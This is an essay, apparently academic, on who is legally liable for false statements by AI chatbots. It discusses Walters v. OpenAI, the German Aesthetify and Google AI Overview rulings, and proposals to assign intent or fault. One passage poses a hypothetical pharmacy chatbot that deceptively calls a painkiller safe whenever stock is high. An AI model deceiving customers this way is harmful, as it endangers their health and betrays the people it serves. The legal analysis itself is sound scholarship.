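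According to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings about this, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. He worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. So the court decided what the output communicated by looking at the reader's situation, without considering what ChatGPT meant. This fits the argument's first premise, that outputs have a public meaning, but it makes the result depend heavily on who is reading, since the same sentence might have defamed Walters if it had reached a trusting reader.

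Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would produce false statements. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable however much care it took. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher would have done and that OpenAI had done less, and he offered no evidence of either. The pharmacy in the calculation above is in a weaker position than OpenAI, because its critics can name a precaution and what it would cost.

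The court also found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified, without contradiction, that the company had made great efforts to reduce such errors. Walters had also admitted that the output had not harmed him.

This is one of the few places where a view about the system's mind could have changed the legal analysis. In 1974 the Supreme Court let a verdict stand against a newspaper publisher because a staff reporter had knowingly written falsehoods, even though his employers hadn't known. If ChatGPT counted as OpenAI's reporter and "knew" that the accusation was invented, OpenAI's precautions might not have been a complete defence. The Georgia court looked only at what OpenAI itself had done and known. That approach makes the case easier to decide, but a public figure may get nothing for a serious falsehood if no person at the company knew of it.

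Goldman doubts that courts can learn much from such a weak claim. He also points out that if warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes are enough to defeat a defamation claim, almost no such claim can succeed. And if courts measure care by industry standards, he notes, OpenAI largely sets the standard it has to meet.

### American cases with readers who believed the output

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of lost business, which Walters lacked. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers began cancelling contracts late in 2024. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits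 by December 2026.

If Wolf River's account is right, real readers believed the output and acted on it, so Google can't defend itself by pointing to a reader who doubted it, as Riehl did. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business rather than a public figure, the company will probably need to prove only negligence to recover its losses. The court can decide both questions without a theory about what Google's system believed.

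Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google. The Meta case settled in August 2025 without a judgment, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on bias in AI. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. According to Claims Journal (2026), he alleges that its chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who had seen or believed the statements and hadn't shown actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026, calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

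A refusal to dismiss lets the case continue, but Starbuck still has to prove his allegations. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports his claim that he repeatedly warned Google's engineers and lawyers before he sued, and that Google "sat back and did nothing". If he can prove this, he may be able to show that particular people knew the system was producing these falsehoods and let it continue, which bears directly on actual malice. Other people whom the chatbot defames can also improve their legal position by warning the company in writing, because a warning gives it knowledge that it might otherwise lack.

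### German orders to stop

German courts have gone further against AI companies, partly because claimants there often ask for an injunction, an order to stop making a statement, which a court can grant without finding anyone at fault. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) lists this among several German rulings on AI-generated statements and notes that the court applied the law that protects the reputation of people and organisations.

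A judgment of 12 May 2026 by the higher regional court OLG Hamm deals most directly with a lack of intention. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors known to the German public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. A consumer association asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. When asked further questions, it gave the doctors two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. The association sued under the law against misleading commercial practices.

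Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what it answered. The judges accepted that nobody could trace an individual answer to a human decision, but thought this made no difference, because Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could influence its answers. It had shown this after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". The judges compared the chatbot with a program that assembles contracts from users' answers, whose operation Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the business that ran it.

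They also described the chatbot as a mere "technical means", not a third party. As in Air Canada's case, the result doesn't seem to depend on that description. The same German statute makes businesses responsible for violations by their employees, so Aesthetify would also have been responsible if a receptionist had invented the titles.

German law lets a court order a false statement to stop without considering anyone's state of mind, but the court must examine human fault before it punishes a violation. Under the order, Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000, or its directors face detention, only if a violation is culpable. If the chatbot invents another title, a court will have to ask whether people at the company failed to take proper precautions.

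DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the Canadian and Hamm rulings as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. It also describes a Californian law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, so the law rules out Air Canada's argument but not OpenAI's. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed.

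### Whether an AI overview is Google's own statement

Aesthetify's chatbot described its own company, but search engines mostly describe other people and rely on other people's websites, so it is harder to say whose statement the result is. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich decided this question against Google in a case about the "AI Overviews" it places above its search results (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026 someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. It seems to have mixed up the publisher with other firms, and the first source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher.

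German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an intermediary, which has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this protection didn't apply because the overview answered the query in its own words, arranged the material in its own way, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They considered the overview Google's own statement, since Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. Google could also have compared the overview with its sources, but hadn't done so even after the publisher complained.

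Google replied that users could follow the links, and that everyone knows not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared users who read only the overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. They added that nothing in the overview suggested it was unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. The Hamm judges similarly reasoned that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust. This is a good reply to any company that advertises a source of answers and then blames people for believing them. The reasoning conflicts with the weight that the Georgia court gave to OpenAI's warnings, although Riehl was suspicious and the typical search engine user may not be.

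Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view, although Vetrugno thinks the German rulings are converging. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. The court reasoned that users understand that such a summary comes from other websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The two cases involved different areas of law, so both rulings could be right. Both courts asked how an ordinary user would understand the text and what the operator contributed to it, without asking what the system meant.

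The Munich ruling isn't final. According to Connor, reporting for Deutsche Welle, Google said that it would appeal.

### Risky agents without intentions

Two American proposals would give courts a more general approach. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could escape liability by delegating work to programs. If an area of law requires an intention, and the program that did the damage has none, nobody may be liable. They would therefore hold AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. In practice, this means holding the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the programs to those standards.

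Ayres and Balkin would change defamation law in particular. The actual-malice rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program can't be afraid. So they think a defamatory output should be compared to a defective product rather than to a reckless journalist. Each business in the chain of production would then have a reason to reduce the risk, for instance by installing filters. Under this approach, Walters could have argued about the design of ChatGPT without showing what anyone at OpenAI knew about him.

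One objection is that the threat of liability can still frighten the people who run a program, even if it can't frighten the program. A company that faced liability for every false sentence about a politician might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians, and users would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin could answer that they require reasonable precautions, not perfection. But courts must then decide which precautions are reasonable, the issue on which Walters failed. That is difficult when the technology changes every few months and the companies being judged hold most of the evidence.

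Another objection concerns the premise in their title. They write that current AI agents don't have intentions "in the way that humans do", a claim about minds that some philosophers would dispute. The proposal would work just as well without this claim. Courts could apply objective standards because nobody can reliably tell what a program intends, and those standards would still apply if the program turned out to have intentions.

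### Intent as a legal tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay think that people who deny intentions to AI systems underestimate how far the law has already moved away from relying on inner states. In their view, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably appeared serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge to the company. So judges could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without supposing that it has a mind.

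Gervais and Nay would attribute a system's conduct to an identifiable human or corporate principal, much as an employer answers for an employee. This wouldn't give the system rights or make it a legal person.

To show that AI systems behave in ways that courts associate with intent, Gervais and Nay gave an agent the task of building a small web server and repeatedly obstructed it by removing software it needed, blocking its access to files and corrupting its settings. In 50 trials, the agent looked for other ways to do the job and never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often when all the obstacles were present, because it then abandoned its original plan and tried something quite different. Gervais and Nay point out that criminal courts treat this kind of persistence as evidence of purpose.

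The experiment shows that the agent's behaviour was organised around a goal, but somebody else had given it that goal. It provides little evidence about false statements, because a program can work persistently on a web server without aiming to mislead anybody.

The legal argument also has a gap. When jurors infer a defendant's purpose from his conduct, they normally treat the conduct as evidence of what he was trying to do, and he can answer with evidence that he was sleepwalking or had made a mistake. The inference is good because people who behave that way usually have that purpose. It doesn't follow that intent is nothing more than behaviour, or that the inference works for something very unlike a person. Contract law supports Gervais and Nay much better, because the farmer lost whether or not he was joking.

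Gervais and Nay's disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is narrower than it seems, because Ayres and Balkin also let the law ascribe intentions, by presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. But the difference could matter to the pharmacy. Suppose it uses chatbot B, which tells customers that a painkiller is safe whenever the shop has too much of it, and nobody at the pharmacy knows. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the pharmacy and the software firm had tested the chatbot properly. Gervais and Nay's approach might let a court treat the pattern as intentional deception and attribute it to the pharmacy, which could lead to heavier penalties. Those penalties exist mainly for people who choose to do wrong, and here nobody may have done so. However, a rule that required a guilty person would reward managers who avoided finding out what their chatbot was doing.

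Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose an intermediate approach that would use a system's observable features as evidence about the people who made it. The goals it pursues would be evidence of what those people intended, the consequences it can predict would be evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards would be evidence of how careful they were. For chatbot B, this would mean asking why anyone gave a medicines adviser the stock figures. This seems the most promising of the three approaches where the law requires a guilty mind, because it looks for one in people, who certainly have minds, though it will fail when no person was at fault.

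### Duties to be accurate

In all these cases, a victim must be able to point to a particular harmful statement. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more worried about small errors, oversimplifications and biased answers that nobody sues over. They call this "careless speech" and argue that it gradually damages science, education and public debate. For example, a chatbot can give millions of readers a slightly misleading summary of a historical event without harming any one of them enough to justify a lawsuit.

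Wachter and colleagues surveyed EU law and concluded that it contains few duties to tell the truth, which mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. They propose a new duty on companies that provide language models to reduce careless speech, draw on a wider range of sources, and decide through open, democratic processes what counts as reliable. The most promising precedent they found was a 2013 German ruling that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich judges have since gone further, reasoning that autocomplete only suggests a question while an overview gives an answer.

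The proposed duty falls on companies, so it doesn't require a model to care about the truth. However, it is hard to tell when a company has broken that duty. Judges can check whether two doctors are specialists, but they would struggle to decide when a summary of the French Revolution is too simple. Letting a regulator decide would also raise the fear of official censorship that led Evans and colleagues to limit their truthfulness standards to egregious falsehoods.

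The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb relied on this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed this with true details such as the name of his home town.

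A false sentence about Holmen is inaccurate whether or not anyone knew it was false, although the EU's highest court has held that regulators can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Correcting the error is difficult because a language model, unlike an office file, has no single entry for Holmen to change, and filtering his name out of the answers leaves whatever produced the sentence in place. The rule also protects only living people. The Munich judges noted that it couldn't help the publishing house, and it wouldn't help the pharmacy's customer either, because the chatbot's mistake was about two medicines.

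### False advice as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive might help the pharmacy's customer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and injures someone. The customer would normally claim against the software firm or the company that trained the model, since the pharmacy made neither the software nor the model.

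But the directive's introductory text also states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper whose column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader's skin reacted badly. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object.

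The software firm could argue that its chatbot's "yes" was likewise just bad advice. The customer could reply that a newspaper still works when it carries a mistaken column, but this chatbot's whole purpose is to produce answers about medicines, so a dangerous answer is more like a blood-sugar meter showing the wrong number. The meter seems the better comparison, though the EU's courts haven't yet decided the question. An American court made a similar distinction in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death. It let claims about the defective design of a chatbot app go ahead, but not claims about the ideas the app expressed.

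Even on the generous reading, the directive would cover few of the false statements described here, because it provides compensation only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It would not cover Moffatt's fare, Wolf River's lost contracts or the damage to Starbuck's reputation.

### What a finding of liability says about the speaker

The cases strongly support the weak conclusion that somebody can be accountable for a system's claims before anyone knows whether it has a mind. Judges in Canada, the United States and Germany have interpreted systems' outputs, compared them with the facts and decided what companies owed, all without needing a theory of machine belief.

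The same judgments don't answer the philosophers' question. The Munich judges called the overview Google's "own" statement partly for a practical reason. The linked websites had never accused the publisher of anything, so the publisher couldn't sue them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones might have nobody to hold responsible. That is a good reason to hold Google responsible, but it isn't evidence that Google asserted anything, or that its system didn't. Courts can hold people liable for acts they didn't perform, as they do when they make owners pay for dog bites.

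Letting people sue an AI system directly wouldn't settle much either. Gervais and Nay point out that under the law of several American states, an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company sold misleading medical advice, a customer it misled could sue it and collect damages. The court wouldn't need to form an opinion about the program running the company, and the judgment wouldn't show whether the program had lost anything.
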